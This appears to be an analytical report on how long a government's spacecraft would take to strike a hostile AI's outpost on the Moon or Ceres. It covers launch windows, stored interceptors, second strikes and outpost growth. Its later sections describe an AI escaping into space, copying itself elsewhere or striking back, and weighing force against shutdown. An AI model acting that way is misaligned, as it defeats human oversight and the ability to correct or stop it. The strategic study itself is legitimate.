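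No nuclear thermal rocket has flown. The United States ran nuclear thermal engines on test stands in the 1960s and early 1970s. NASA and the US defence research agency DARPA planned to fly one in 2027 but cancelled the project, called DRACO, in 2025. A government that needed to strike in the next few years couldn't rely on one.

Electric engines have a much faster exhaust and far less thrust. The spacecraft in *High-temperature photovoltaics for solar-electric Oberth maneuvers* weighs 15.2 tonnes and has an exhaust speed of about 59 km/s. At Earth's distance from the Sun, its solar panels would supply 334 kilowatts, about 16 times as much as Psyche's, but its thrust would be only about 8.5 newtons, less than the weight of one kilogram on Earth. That would change the craft's speed by about 48 metres per second per day, so each km/s would take about three weeks.

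Low thrust also loses the benefit of the Oberth effect. A craft that spirals slowly out of low Earth orbit needs about 7.8 km/s to escape, compared with 3.2 km/s for one strong burn. At 48 metres per second per day, the spiral alone would last more than five months. A chemical rocket should therefore carry the craft away from Earth before the electric engine takes over.

Starting from that point, the craft would take roughly two years to spiral out to Ceres, because sunlight there is less than a seventh as strong as at Earth. It would arrive at almost the same speed as Ceres after using about a fifth of its mass as propellant. A chemical craft that matches speed with Ceres has to start with nine times its final mass. Electric engines are therefore useful when a craft has to stop at its target, but they are a poor choice for urgent missions.

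Electric engines can also use launch dates that don't suit chemical engines. Barbee and colleagues studied sending a copy of the Psyche spacecraft to the asteroid 2024 YR4. It could leave at several times between January and June 2028 and match speed with the asteroid in mid-2029. A chemical spacecraft flying on those dates would be mostly propellant.

The solar-electric study proposes compensating for the weak sunlight by flying to within 0.3 AU of the Sun, where the panels would produce almost 2 megawatts and the thrust would reach 50 newtons. The craft would carry 3 tonnes to 200 AU in 25 years, with help from Jupiter's gravity. Its panels would have to survive 400 °C. For a strike on the asteroid belt, the detour would waste time, because the fall to 0.3 AU alone takes more than three months.

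A reactor would keep an electric engine at full power all the way out. With the same 334 kilowatts, the craft could match speed with Ceres in less than a year. But the reactor would probably weigh several times the 1.7 tonnes that the study allows for panels and electronics, and no space agency has one that powerful. NASA announced in March 2026 that it would send a much smaller reactor-powered electric craft, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, to Mars by the end of 2028.

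### Why each extra km/s saves less time

The table shows how quickly a craft can reach Ceres's distance if it leaves a 200 km orbit in one burn, straight along Earth's path. The last two columns give the starting mass for each tonne of final mass.

| Delta-v (km/s) | Flight time (days) | Starting mass, chemical exhaust at 4.4 km/s (tonnes) | Starting mass, nuclear thermal exhaust at 9 km/s (tonnes) |
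|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 473 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 7.1 | 208 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 158 | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 121 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 101 | 94 | 9.2 |

Raising delta-v from 4.9 to 7.1 km/s saves almost nine months. Going from 7.1 to 15 km/s saves less than three months, and another 5 km/s saves 20 days. On the faster routes, halving the flight time takes about twice the speed, while the starting mass grows exponentially with delta-v.

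The 121-day flight doesn't strictly need a nuclear engine. A full Starship carrying both CASTOR stages could give 2 or 3 tonnes a delta-v of 15 km/s, because each stage drops its empty casing before the next one fires. The impactor would close on Ceres at about 32 km/s, and each kilogram would carry as much energy as roughly 120 kg of TNT. Hitting a small outpost at that speed would be very hard, because a camera that could pick out the target from 250,000 km would leave just over two hours for corrections.

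Extra energy can save more time before launch than during the flight. If the orbits are treated as circles in the same plane, the 15 km/s burn, which gives an excess speed of 20 km/s, lets a craft leave for Ceres on roughly half of all dates. The longest wait falls from about 370 days at a C3 of 100 to about eight months, although craft that leave near the edges of the window take around a year to arrive.

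## Would interceptors already waiting in space arrive sooner?

Interceptors waiting in lunar orbit could hit any point on the Moon within about three hours, while a ready rocket on Earth would take up to two or three days, and longer for the far side. For asteroids, storing a craft near Earth saves only the time it takes to launch, because the craft still has to wait for the same alignment as a rocket on the ground. Interceptors spread around the Sun would shorten that wait but need more delta-v to reach distant targets such as Ceres.

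### What a waiting craft saves, and where it loses time

A craft already in space can't be delayed by bad weather or a restarted countdown. *Optimum Location to Intercept Interstellar Objects with Build-and-wait Missions* (López Llobet and Hein, 2022) compares storing spacecraft on Earth with storing them in space for missions to interstellar objects, which cross the solar system once, at high speed and with little warning. It rates the response from space as immediate. Its estimates for a response from the ground range from days or months to decades, depending on how quickly the owner can get a rocket.

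They also expected storage in space to cost less, because nobody has to keep a rocket on standby. But they preferred to store the craft on Earth, where engineers can test and repair it and radiation doesn't wear it out. A government with a rocket and payload ready has even less reason to store interceptors in space, since it can launch within about a day.

An interceptor in low Earth orbit can wait longer for a chance to depart than one on the ground. A launch site lines up with the Moon twice a day, but a craft in orbit stays in nearly the same plane, which drifts by only about 5 degrees a day for an orbit like the International Space Station's. The Moon moves 13 degrees a day in the opposite direction, so it crosses that plane about once every ten days. For an asteroid, the departure direction barely changes from day to day, so the plane can take five weeks or more to line up again.

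### Interceptors in orbit around the Moon

A craft orbiting 100 km above the Moon moves at 1.63 km/s and circles it every 118 minutes. If it slows by 23 m/s, it reaches the ground on the opposite side of the Moon 57 minutes later, but at such a shallow angle that a low hill could block it. If it instead fires its engine to add 1 km/s straight down about 170 km short of the target, it hits in less than two minutes, at 2.0 km/s and from 30 degrees above the horizon.

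An interceptor orbiting the Moon may have to wait for its target to pass underneath. The plane of a polar orbit stays fixed while the Moon turns beneath it once every 27.3 days, so a site on the Moon's equator passes under the plane only every 13.7 days. A rocket ready to launch from Earth can hit the near side in less than two days, and a single interceptor that waited for its target would beat that only about one time in seven.

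A planner can put interceptors into several polar planes or give each one enough propellant to turn. All polar orbits cross above the poles, and a craft there can turn onto a path over any site. The turn takes

delta-v = 2 × speed × sin(half the angle)

The table gives the worst case for a site on the equator.

| Evenly spaced polar planes | Longest wait without turning (days) | Largest turn needed to avoid waiting | Delta-v for the turn (km/s) |
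|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 90° | 2.31 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 45° | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 22.5° | 0.64 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 13° | 0.37 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 6.4° | 0.18 |

A craft that turns can hit its target in less than three hours, including the time to reach the pole where it turns. To strike anywhere on the Moon and also make the steep final burn, a single craft needs about 3.3 km/s of delta-v. Storable propellants with an exhaust speed of 3.1 km/s would make up about two-thirds of its mass. Unlike a craft from Earth, it could reach the far side and the patch behind the eastern edge as quickly as anywhere else.

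Sites near the poles are much easier to reach because an interceptor in polar orbit passes close to them on every circuit. Turning to hit any point within about 150 km of a pole takes a delta-v of no more than 0.14 km/s. One interceptor would be enough to cover an outpost near the south pole.

Interceptors in lunar orbit would arrive quickly but hit at only 2.0 km/s. At that speed, each kilogram carries the energy of about half a kilogram of TNT, while each kilogram of a craft on the 27-hour flight from Earth carries 4.6 times as much. Entering lunar orbit also takes a braking burn of about 0.8 km/s, which reduces the mass that 100 tonnes in low Earth orbit can deliver from 49 tonnes to about 38. The Moon's uneven gravity disturbs low orbits, so the interceptors would use more propellant to hold their orbits. They would also be easy targets for a hostile AI on the surface.

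### Leaving for Ceres without Earth's help

An interceptor could instead wait in orbit around the Sun, at the same distance from the Sun as Earth but far from Earth itself. Because it has already escaped Earth's gravity, the Oberth effect no longer helps its departure burn, and its engine has to supply the whole excess speed.

A waiting interceptor therefore needs 6.3 km/s for the slowest flight to Ceres, compared with 4.9 km/s from low Earth orbit. The masses below are based on a hydrogen engine for the craft leaving Earth orbit and storable propellants for the waiting one.

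| Flight time to Ceres (days) | Delta-v from a 200 km Earth orbit (km/s) | Delta-v from a solar orbit at 1 AU (km/s) | Starting mass per tonne of final mass, Earth orbit (tonnes) | Starting mass per tonne of final mass, solar orbit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 473 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| 313 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| 273 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 208 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 25 |

Barbee and colleagues note that propellant usually makes up less than 60% of a spacecraft's mass, and that a craft with much more than that would probably need several stages. At 60% propellant, a stored craft has about 2.8 km/s of delta-v, less than half what it needs for Ceres. An interceptor for the asteroid belt would therefore have to be a small multistage rocket that still worked after years in space.

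An interceptor stored in solar orbit needs less delta-v than one starting in low Earth orbit when the required excess speed is below 3.9 km/s, half the orbital speed there. For the Eros-like asteroid at 1.5 AU, the stored craft needs 2.8 km/s, which an ordinary spacecraft could manage, instead of 3.6 km/s.

### Spreading platforms around the Sun

A platform in Earth's orbit takes a year to go around the Sun, so it lines up with Ceres every 466 days, as Earth does. A platform a quarter of the way around the orbit from Earth also lines up every 466 days, but at a different time. If the starting points are evenly spaced, the longest wait is 466 days divided by their number. In this table, Earth counts as one of the starting points, and both orbits are treated as circles in the same plane.

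| Starting points, including Earth | Longest wait for Ceres (days) | Longest wait plus the 473-day flight (days) | Longest wait plus the 273-day flight (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 466 | 939 | 739 |
| 2 | 233 | 706 | 506 |
| 4 | 117 | 590 | 390 |
| 6 | 78 | 551 | 351 |

Three platforms cut the longest wait by almost a year, but two more save only 39 days. Once there are four starting points, putting more propellant on each platform saves far more time than adding platforms. A rocket on Earth that uses the 208-day flight takes at most 674 days, and four starting points with the slowest flight would shorten that maximum by less than three months.

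For the asteroid at 1.5 AU, four starting points reduce the longest wait from 26 months to less than seven. The Hohmann transfer adds a little over eight months, so the total is about 15 months at worst. A government that had just missed the launch date on Earth would need about 30 months, even with a fast flight. But the craft from the platform would arrive at only 2.6 km/s, while the fast flight from Earth would arrive at about 10 km/s.

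Platforms also take years to set up. To reach the far side of the Sun from Earth, a craft can leave low Earth orbit with a burn of 3.3 km/s, enter an orbit slightly larger than Earth's, and fall behind. After three laps, which take three and a half years, it needs another 1.4 km/s to stop drifting. Platforms are therefore useful only if a government prepares long before it needs to strike. But platforms at 1 AU can serve many targets, so the government doesn't have to know in advance which asteroid an AI will choose.

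### What studies of stored spacecraft have found

ESA plans to launch the first craft that will wait in space for an unknown target. Comet Interceptor is meant to fly past a comet making its first visit from the outer edge of the solar system. It will wait near L2, a point about 1.5 million km from Earth on the side away from the Sun, where holding position takes very little propellant. ESA's *Mission Status and Plan* lists a launch in 2028 or 2029, a wait of up to five years, and a flight of six months to three years. According to Universe Magazine's *Comet Interceptor mission will be launched ahead of schedule*, the preferred plan is now to share an Ariane 64 rocket with a communications satellite, which would let the craft carry more fuel.

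Comet Interceptor needs little delta-v because it waits for a comet to come close to Earth's orbit. Snodgrass, Mazzotta Epifani and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations on the process of target selection for the Comet Interceptor mission*, report that its engines can provide at least 0.6 km/s of delta-v. If the craft leaves its orbit around L2 at the right moment, this is equivalent to about 1.5 km/s. It has to meet the comet between 0.9 and 1.2 AU from the Sun, close to the plane of Earth's orbit. By the energy equation, an extra 1.5 km/s along Earth's path carries a craft only to about 1.23 AU, so it cannot get near the asteroid belt.

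Comet Interceptor can also reject a comet that is hard to reach and wait for another, whereas a strike on an outpost has to go to one particular place. For example, *Intercepting Interstellar Objects* (Snodgrass, Galand and colleagues, 2025) reports that the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS, discovered in July 2025, would have been beyond the mission's reach even if astronomers had found it much earlier.

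A more powerful stored craft might have managed it. Stern, Protopapa and colleagues (2024) designed one with 3 km/s of delta-v in *A study of an interstellar object explorer (IOE) mission*. Universe Today's *Researchers at SwRI Produced a Mission Concept for Exploring Interstellar Objects* reported that their institute later calculated that the craft could have intercepted 3I/ATLAS. The craft would wait at a balance point between the Earth and the Moon, which avoids the problem of leaving from a free solar orbit. On command, it would drop towards Earth, pass 400 km above it less than four days later, and fire its engine there while moving at high speed. It would leave Earth with an excess speed of up to 7.35 km/s.

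The craft can't drop until the Moon, and the balance point with it, reaches the right part of its orbit, which can take up to 28 days. Stern and colleagues also considered launching the same craft from Earth, where the rocket would take it to escape speed and its own engine would then raise the excess speed to 8.6 km/s. For a strike on Ceres at a node, the flight would take about 242 days from Earth, compared with 294 days from the balance point plus up to a month before the craft passes Earth. The stored craft would therefore arrive seven to twelve weeks later than one launched from Earth on a ready rocket.

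For interstellar objects too, Stern and colleagues found that launching from Earth reached more targets than storing the spacecraft in space, but only if the launch came within 30 days of discovery. They rejected such rapid launches because they thought it impractical to keep a planetary rocket ready for years. Snodgrass and colleagues are more open to them, since commercial rockets now fly so often that a mission could arrange to launch ahead of others already scheduled. They disagree about how quickly a rocket can be ready, so a government with one already waiting would reach more targets by launching from Earth.

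A delayed launch can put a target out of reach. *Interstellar Object Uncertainty Evolution and Effect on Fast Flyby Delivery*, a 2023 study, modelled flights to simulated interstellar objects and found that a 30-day wait before departure made ten of them unreachable, while a 180-day wait made 73, or 36%, unreachable. An asteroid with an outpost, by contrast, would stay in its orbit, so a government that missed one chance to reach it would get another, perhaps years later.

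Chabot and colleagues conclude that their spacecraft design could reach more than 90% of potentially threatening asteroids if launched from Earth, but that a single spacecraft stored in space could not. The Earth-launched design relies on a rocket to supply up to 5.5 km/s of excess speed. A craft stored in solar orbit would have to supply that speed itself, and to provide the full 5.5 km/s at an exhaust speed of 3.1 km/s, 83% of its mass would have to be propellant. The team didn't evaluate several stored spacecraft, but expected them to add cost and complexity. Having several would shorten the wait for a favorable alignment, but each would still have to supply the speed that a launch rocket would otherwise provide.

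The ageing of waiting spacecraft is less of a problem than López Llobet and Hein suggest. Stern and colleagues see ample precedent for spacecraft working for ten years, and some missions have lasted longer. Comet Interceptor's planned life is only six years, partly to limit operating costs. A government that wanted interceptors always in place would have to replace them regularly.

### Redirecting spacecraft that are already flying

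A government with no interceptors in space could still divert a science mission. Barbee and colleagues looked for spacecraft that could visit the asteroid 2024 YR4 and found workable routes for two that were already flying. They judged that a third, Lucy, probably didn't have enough propellant left to get there.

The spacecraft OSIRIS-APEX brought back samples of the asteroid Bennu in 2023 and is now heading for another, Apophis. In early 2024 it had about 525 m/s of delta-v left. Psyche has efficient electric engines, so the table lists the propellant it needs instead of delta-v.

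| Spacecraft | Date of diversion | Arrival at 2024 YR4 | Speed at arrival (km/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSIRIS-APEX | 7 September 2026 | 24 October 2028 | 11.2 | 510 m/s, including a flyby of Apophis |
| OSIRIS-APEX | 17 November 2026 | 1 November 2028 | 9.9 | 300 m/s, including a flyby of Apophis |
| OSIRIS-APEX | 2 January 2027 | 7 November 2028 | 8.2 | 510 m/s |
| OSIRIS-APEX | 8 June 2027 | 1 November 2028 | 9.9 | 1 m/s |
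| Psyche | 15 June 2026 | 12 December 2030 | Matches speed | About 725 kg of propellant |
| Psyche | 3 July 2026 | 27 January 2029 | 8.7 | About 410 kg of propellant |

The June 2027 diversion takes only 1 m/s because OSIRIS-APEX can use Earth's gravity. A tiny change of speed long before an Earth flyby shifts where the craft passes the planet, so Earth bends its path in a different direction. Psyche has no more Earth flybys on its normal route, so it would have needed a long period of thrust to reach one. Both of Psyche's diversion dates have passed, as have the first two for OSIRIS-APEX.

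A spacecraft launched in early June 2028 can reach 2024 YR4 in mid-October, about two weeks before OSIRIS-APEX would arrive if diverted on its 1 m/s route. The asteroid's return towards the Sun sets the arrival date in both cases. Diverting OSIRIS-APEX would also require a decision a year earlier, in June 2027, and would mean giving up its planned stay at Apophis. The diversion would be useful mainly if no other spacecraft could be ready by 2028.

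OSIRIS-APEX was built to approach asteroids slowly, and Barbee and colleagues warn that it might also struggle to find and steer towards one only 60 m across at high speed. They calculated that on an approach at 11.2 km/s, its camera would detect the asteroid about 25 hours before arrival, even if the asteroid were as faint as is plausible. That is about twice the 12 hours they require, so a collision might be possible. At 9.9 km/s, each kilogram of the spacecraft would have as much kinetic energy as nearly 12 kg of TNT releases.

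A spacecraft already far from Earth can have an advantage if the target passes near it. Snodgrass and colleagues cite a calculation that a craft leaving Mars could have reached 3I/ATLAS with much less delta-v than one leaving Earth, because the comet passed closer to Mars than to Earth. But a government can't count on having a suitable spacecraft in the right place, and most spacecraft now in deep space have neither the propellant for a large course change nor the equipment for a fast approach.

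## How long is it from the order to the first hit, and to a second?

With a rocket ready, a strike hits the Moon about one to six days after the order. A strike on Ceres hits between seven months and just over two and a half years after the order, depending on the launch energy and the wait for a launch window. If the government wants to see what the first strike did before launching another, the second hit on Ceres comes at least 466 days after the first. Launching several interceptors in one window avoids that wait, but all of them must launch before anyone knows whether the first one worked.

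### From the order to the first hit

The time from the order to the first hit is the wait for a launch window plus the flight time. The wait ranges from zero, if the order comes just as a window opens, to a full synodic period, if the window has just closed. If the order is equally likely to come on any date, the average wait is half a synodic period, or 233 days for Ceres.

All figures in this table are in days. The last column assumes that a second rocket is also ready, and that the government checks the result of the first strike before launching the second rocket.

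| Target and route | First hit, best case | First hit, average | First hit, worst case | From first hit to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 27-hour flight | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | About 1.5 to 9 |
| Moon, five-day flight | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | About 5.5 to 13 |
| Near-Earth asteroid in the 2024 exercise | About 300 | About 850 | About 1,520 | About 910 |
| Ceres, C3 of 100 | 208 | 441 | 674 | 466 |
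| Ceres, C3 of 40 (lowest energy) | 473 | 706 | 939 | 932 |

Of the two Moon flights, only the five-day one can reach most of the far side. The time between hits on the Moon depends mostly on how long it takes to check the first one. After the Falcon stage crashed there, that check took between a few hours and about a week.

The near-Earth row uses the intercepts that mission designers listed for the imaginary asteroid in the April 2024 exercise. NASA ran the exercise with the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024). The row's average time is almost twice that of the fast route to Ceres, mainly because the designers listed only six intercepts in ten years.

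The Ceres figures are based on circular orbits in the same plane and a rocket that can leave only on the best date. A rocket that can reach a C3 of 100 has about 14 weeks to leave, so the average wait is closer to five months than eight, although craft that leave near the edges of the window fly for longer. The tilt of Ceres's orbit can lengthen the wait, because a government that had to skip a bad window would wait another 466 days. Its worst case would then be 1,140 days, or a little over three years.

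Without a ready spacecraft, every time in the table would be much longer. The exercise's *TTX5 reference sheet* lists a typical build-to-launch time of three years for a flyby craft and five for one that has to stop at the asteroid. For a strike on the Moon, three years of construction would affect the total time far more than any choice of route.

### How a check can cost a whole window

A craft that leaves for Ceres on day 0 by the lowest-energy route arrives on day 473. The next launch date is day 466, a week before the craft arrives, so a government that waits for the result has to launch the second craft on day 932. The second hit then comes on day 1,405, almost four years after the first launch.

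A slightly faster first flight avoids this. With a C3 of 50, the first craft arrives on day 313, which leaves 153 days to study the result before the second craft leaves on day 466. The second craft hits on day 779. The faster flights need only 0.4 km/s more delta-v each, and they bring the second hit forward by 626 days. Raising the C3 from 50 to 100 takes another 1.8 km/s and brings the second hit forward by only another 105 days.

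The gap between the two hits is generally a whole number of synodic periods if both craft fly the same route. One period is enough if the first flight and the check together take less than 466 days. A rocket that can reach a C3 of 50 has a launch window of about six weeks, which leaves some slack. A second craft might still launch at the end of that window if the first took the slow route and the check took only a few days.

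The check may be slow if it depends on telescopes on Earth. In the 2024 exercise, SpaceNews reported, one option for learning more about the asteroid was to wait seven months for it to come back into view. A wait of that length would not delay a second strike on the exercise asteroid, because its last four listed intercepts arrive 30 months apart, and among these, each launch after the first comes at least ten months after the previous arrival.

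A small camera craft flying behind the impactor could send back results much sooner, since a radio signal from Ceres takes at most about half an hour to reach Earth, but it would get only a brief look. According to NASA's slides for the exercise, a flyby should measure an asteroid's size to within about 10% and its mass to within about 50%, while a rendezvous should measure both with an error of less than 1%. A flyby could photograph a crater where the outpost had been, but it might not show whether buried computers were still running.

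A few asteroids allow a second strike without a long wait. One is the 1.05 AU asteroid from the earlier examples. While Earth is slowly overtaking it, the flight takes about 17 days, so a second craft launched a few days after the first hit could arrive three or four weeks after that hit.

### Launching several before seeing the first result

Air defence planners face the same choice on a scale of minutes. Atkinson and Kress, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, describe a tactic called shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender fires a salvo, checks whether it worked and then decides whether to fire again. Pryluk, Shima and Golan, in *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, say this tactic is usually efficient but not always practical, because there may be no time to look. They study an alternative in which the defender fires the second round before assessing the first.

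For Ceres, sending spacecraft one at a time uses fewer of them on average but can take years longer. If each craft independently has a 70% chance of destroying the outpost, at least one of two succeeds 91% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 97% of the time. If the government sends up to three in turn, stopping once the outpost is destroyed, it uses 1.4 on average, but with a C3 of 100 the third doesn't arrive until day 1,140. If it sends all three in the first window, they can all arrive by about day 208.

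Assuming that the craft fail independently is optimistic about the attackers' chances. If the attackers have the outpost's position wrong, or all three craft have the same camera fault, sending more of them won't help much.

The government would also have to choose the number without knowing how hard the target is to destroy. The same problem arose in the 2024 exercise, where NASA estimated that deflecting the asteroid would take one or two impactor launches in a mid-range case but 7 to 12 at the 90th percentile, depending on the launch date.

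Craft launched in the same window can arrive weeks apart. If each leaves on its best date, a craft sent to Ceres with a C3 of 80 arrives about three weeks after one with a C3 of 100, although they launch only about three days apart. Controllers could see the first result and then steer the second craft to a different part of the outpost. With 20 days to go, moving the aim point by 500 km takes about 0.3 m/s. Hitting a site on the other side of Ceres takes up to about 130 m/s, because the craft has to arrive up to four and a half hours later, when the asteroid has turned. A spacecraft could carry the propellant for that if its designers planned for it.

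So the second craft is committed to Ceres, though controllers can still choose where it hits, and the government can't keep it for a later emergency. If the first strike succeeds, controllers can steer the others to miss. A 1 m/s push 20 days before impact moves a craft's path by 1,700 km, more than the width of Ceres.

### What if the target moves?

A free-flying outpost could be a cluster of satellites or a factory in its own orbit around the Sun. If it changes speed by 1 m/s when the interceptor is 100 days away, it ends up about 8,600 km from where the attackers expected it. A 1,000-tonne outpost would need only about 320 kg of ordinary storable propellant to do this.

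The correction the interceptor needs after the outpost dodges depends on when someone notices the manoeuvre. If telescopes detect it at once, the correction is about 1 m/s. With one day left, it is 100 m/s. If nobody notices until the interceptor's own camera spots the outpost from 250,000 km, at a closing speed of 16 km/s, the correction is about 550 m/s, and the outpost can then move again.

An outpost fixed to a large asteroid can't escape this way. *Enhanced Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Large Potentially Hazardous Asteroids* (2019) calculates that a 3.56-tonne impactor would change the speed of Apophis, an asteroid a few hundred metres wide, by 0.38 mm/s, which moves it about 3 km in 100 days. The paper proposes using a 205-tonne impactor instead, mostly rock collected in space, which would change the speed by about 40 mm/s and move Apophis about 340 km in the same time. Ceres has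 more than ten billion times the mass of Apophis, so for this purpose its orbit is fixed.

Small asteroids are an intermediate case. Changing the speed of a 50 m asteroid by 1 m/s would take about 50 tonnes of storable propellant, which an AI with a working factory might well manage.

Machinery on a large asteroid can still move across the surface. A rover travelling at 1 km/h covers 2,400 km in 100 days, enough to reach any point on Ceres. The attackers could redirect a craft in flight, as above, but only if they knew where the machinery had gone.

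### What if the target grows?

If an outpost doubles in size every D days, then during a delay of T days it grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

The table gives the result for two assumed doubling times, one year and 30 days, to show how much it depends on this choice. Nobody has measured such a rate.

| Delay from order to first hit | Growth if the outpost doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every 30 days |
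|---|---|---|
| 6 days (Moon, worst case) | 1.01 times | 1.15 times |
| 208 days (Ceres, C3 of 100, best case) | 1.5 times | 120 times |
| 441 days (Ceres, C3 of 100, average) | 2.3 times | 27,000 times |
| 706 days (Ceres, lowest energy, average) | 3.8 times | 12 million times |
| 939 days (Ceres, lowest energy, worst case) | 5.9 times | 2.6 billion times |

An outpost that starts with 100 tonnes of machinery and doubles every year has about 230 tonnes after 441 days. It is probably still a single site, and a strike planned for the original might well work. If it doubles every 30 days, it has 2.7 million tonnes, and the target is completely different from the one the attackers saw when they ordered the strike. Growth that fast would probably slow well before then, as the outpost ran short of power, ways to shed heat, or some scarce element.

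Even yearly doubling is faster than the growth in one optimistic proposal for industry on the Moon. Centauri Dreams (2017) describes a plan by Philip Metzger and colleagues to land nearly self-replicating robotic factories that would grow to millions of tonnes of equipment within a few decades. If the industry started with 10 tonnes and reached a million tonnes in 30 years, it would double about every 22 months.

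No outpost could grow like this today. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that no existing system can copy or repair itself away from Earth without supplies from home. It estimates that industry able to do so is roughly 50 to 200 years away, but calls this range heuristic and dependent on progress in AI and robotics. Until then, an outpost can grow only as fast as rockets deliver parts, and a government that controls the launch sites can stop those deliveries without waiting for a launch window.

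Growth matters even more for a second strike. The shortest gap between checked strikes on Ceres is 466 days, in which an outpost that doubles every year grows 2.4 times. Unless the first strike destroys at least 59% of the outpost, it will be larger than before when the second arrives. With a 30-day doubling time, the first strike would have to leave less than one part in 47,000. If it destroyed 99%, the outpost would be back to its old size in about 200 days, before the next launch window opened. With growth that fast, the salvo is the only sensible choice, however many spacecraft it takes.

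### The argument over flight time since 1958

Homer Boushey, a US Air Force brigadier general, made the best-known military argument from flight times in space. In a speech in Washington on 28 January 1958, he called for a missile base on the Moon, which he described as "a retaliation base of unequaled advantage", according to The Space Review's *Nuking the site from orbit*. He thought the base would be useful because the long flight from Earth would prevent a surprise attack on it. To destroy it before attacking the United States, the Soviets would have to launch at it two to two and a half days earlier, and the launch would give them away. If they attacked the United States first, missiles from the Moon would hit them about 48 hours later.

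According to *He Who Controls the Moon Controls the Earth* (2015), he expected the base to detect the light and heat of the Soviet rockets at once. He also thought the Moon's weak gravity would let a hidden base on the far side launch its missiles without rocket engines, giving the Soviets much less warning than the Americans.

Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, called the idea "utter nonsense" two months later. According to The Press' *Scientist Says Moon Strategy Is Nonsense* (1958), he argued that a warhead would have to travel 240,000 miles out and 240,000 miles back to hit a target 5,000 miles away. It would take five days to return, and the war might be over by then, while a missile on Earth could reach any target in 20 minutes. He also said an enemy with rockets as good as America's could bomb the base.

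Boushey's two days and DuBridge's five are both correct, for different routes. The lowest-energy path, which leaves the Moon's surface at 2.5 km/s, takes five days. Leaving at 2.9 km/s cuts the flight to about two days.

Most experts who looked at the question sided with DuBridge. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958) called most schemes for bombing from space "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job", but said unforeseen military uses might turn up. Lieutenant General Donald Putt, who also wanted a lunar base, admitted to Congress that not all experts agreed with him, according to Time's *A Shot at the Moon*. The Air Force paid for studies anyway. In 1959 several of the contractors concluded that Earth orbit was better than the Moon for watching the Earth, although Boeing proposed missile silos on the Moon. The Space Review found no mention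 of lunar missiles in the main works on nuclear deterrence from that time.

Boushey's point about warning applies to a strike on an outpost, with the AI in the position of his base. An AI that sees the departure burn has two days to respond on the Moon, or 208 on Ceres. It could use that time to move, copy itself elsewhere or strike back. DuBridge's objection about speed doesn't apply, because he was comparing launches from the Moon with missiles that could hit the same target in 20 minutes, and nothing on Earth can hit the Moon or Ceres that fast.

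*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a later essay from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argues that steering an asteroid at Earth would make a poor weapon partly because it is slow. The victim would see it coming, and the political situation might change before it arrived. The essay cites a RAND estimate that such an attack would take months at best. Both points also apply to a strike on the asteroid belt, where a government could lose an election while its interceptor was still on the way. However, a spacecraft is far easier to divert with a small push than an asteroid, so the strike would be easier to call off.

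Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens*, considers an extreme case: whether one civilisation could safely destroy another around a different star. The attacker's information is centuries out of date by the time its weapons arrive, and the victim has been developing all that time. To escape retaliation, the attacker must find every target, hit them all, destroy the victim's ability to recover, and not provoke anyone else. Even with 95% confidence in each of these four steps, the chance of a counterattack is about 19%. Korhonen concludes that a rational civilisation wouldn't strike first.

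Within the solar system the problem is milder. Telescopes can keep watching an asteroid during the flight, with a delay of minutes, and controllers can send the craft new instructions. But Korhonen's worry about survivors applies at any distance. He gives the example of 5,000 survivors growing by 1% a year to seven billion. (He says this takes a little over 700 years, but it would take about 1,400.) Machines that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in about 20 years.

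Writers on AI disagree about whether an AI's move into space would make conflict more likely. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, thinks it could make conflict less likely. In a model by Saklakov, an AI faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step and can end the threat by force at a fixed, one-time loss. Potapov argues that both the chance and the loss would change over time if the AI could build industry away from Earth. Early on, it would lose a lot by fighting because it would still need precision parts from Earth. Later, its chance of being shut down would fall as it needed Earth less. The AI would therefore often do better to cooperate first, and humans who understood this would have less reason to attack early.

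A government could draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If its power to stop the AI shrinks every year, its best chance is now, and the delays in the table are a reason to give the order even sooner. To hit Ceres before an outpost becomes independent, it would have to give the order about 441 days ahead on average, while the AI might still be cooperating. Korhonen describes similar reasoning in 1954, when a US military study group proposed provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. Potapov accepts that humans may be unable to promise continued cooperation and the AI may be unable to prove its intentions. He presents his argument as qualitative and doesn't claim that it removes the need for alignment.

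In the comments on *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, the person who thought that a projectile could wreck a giant laser expected an AI on Earth to have the advantage until its rival in space could draw on far more energy. The post's author tended to agree, but replied that an AI farther out could gather the same resources. The times in the table fit that reply, since moving from the Moon to Ceres would increase an AI's time to prepare for a strike from days to months or years.
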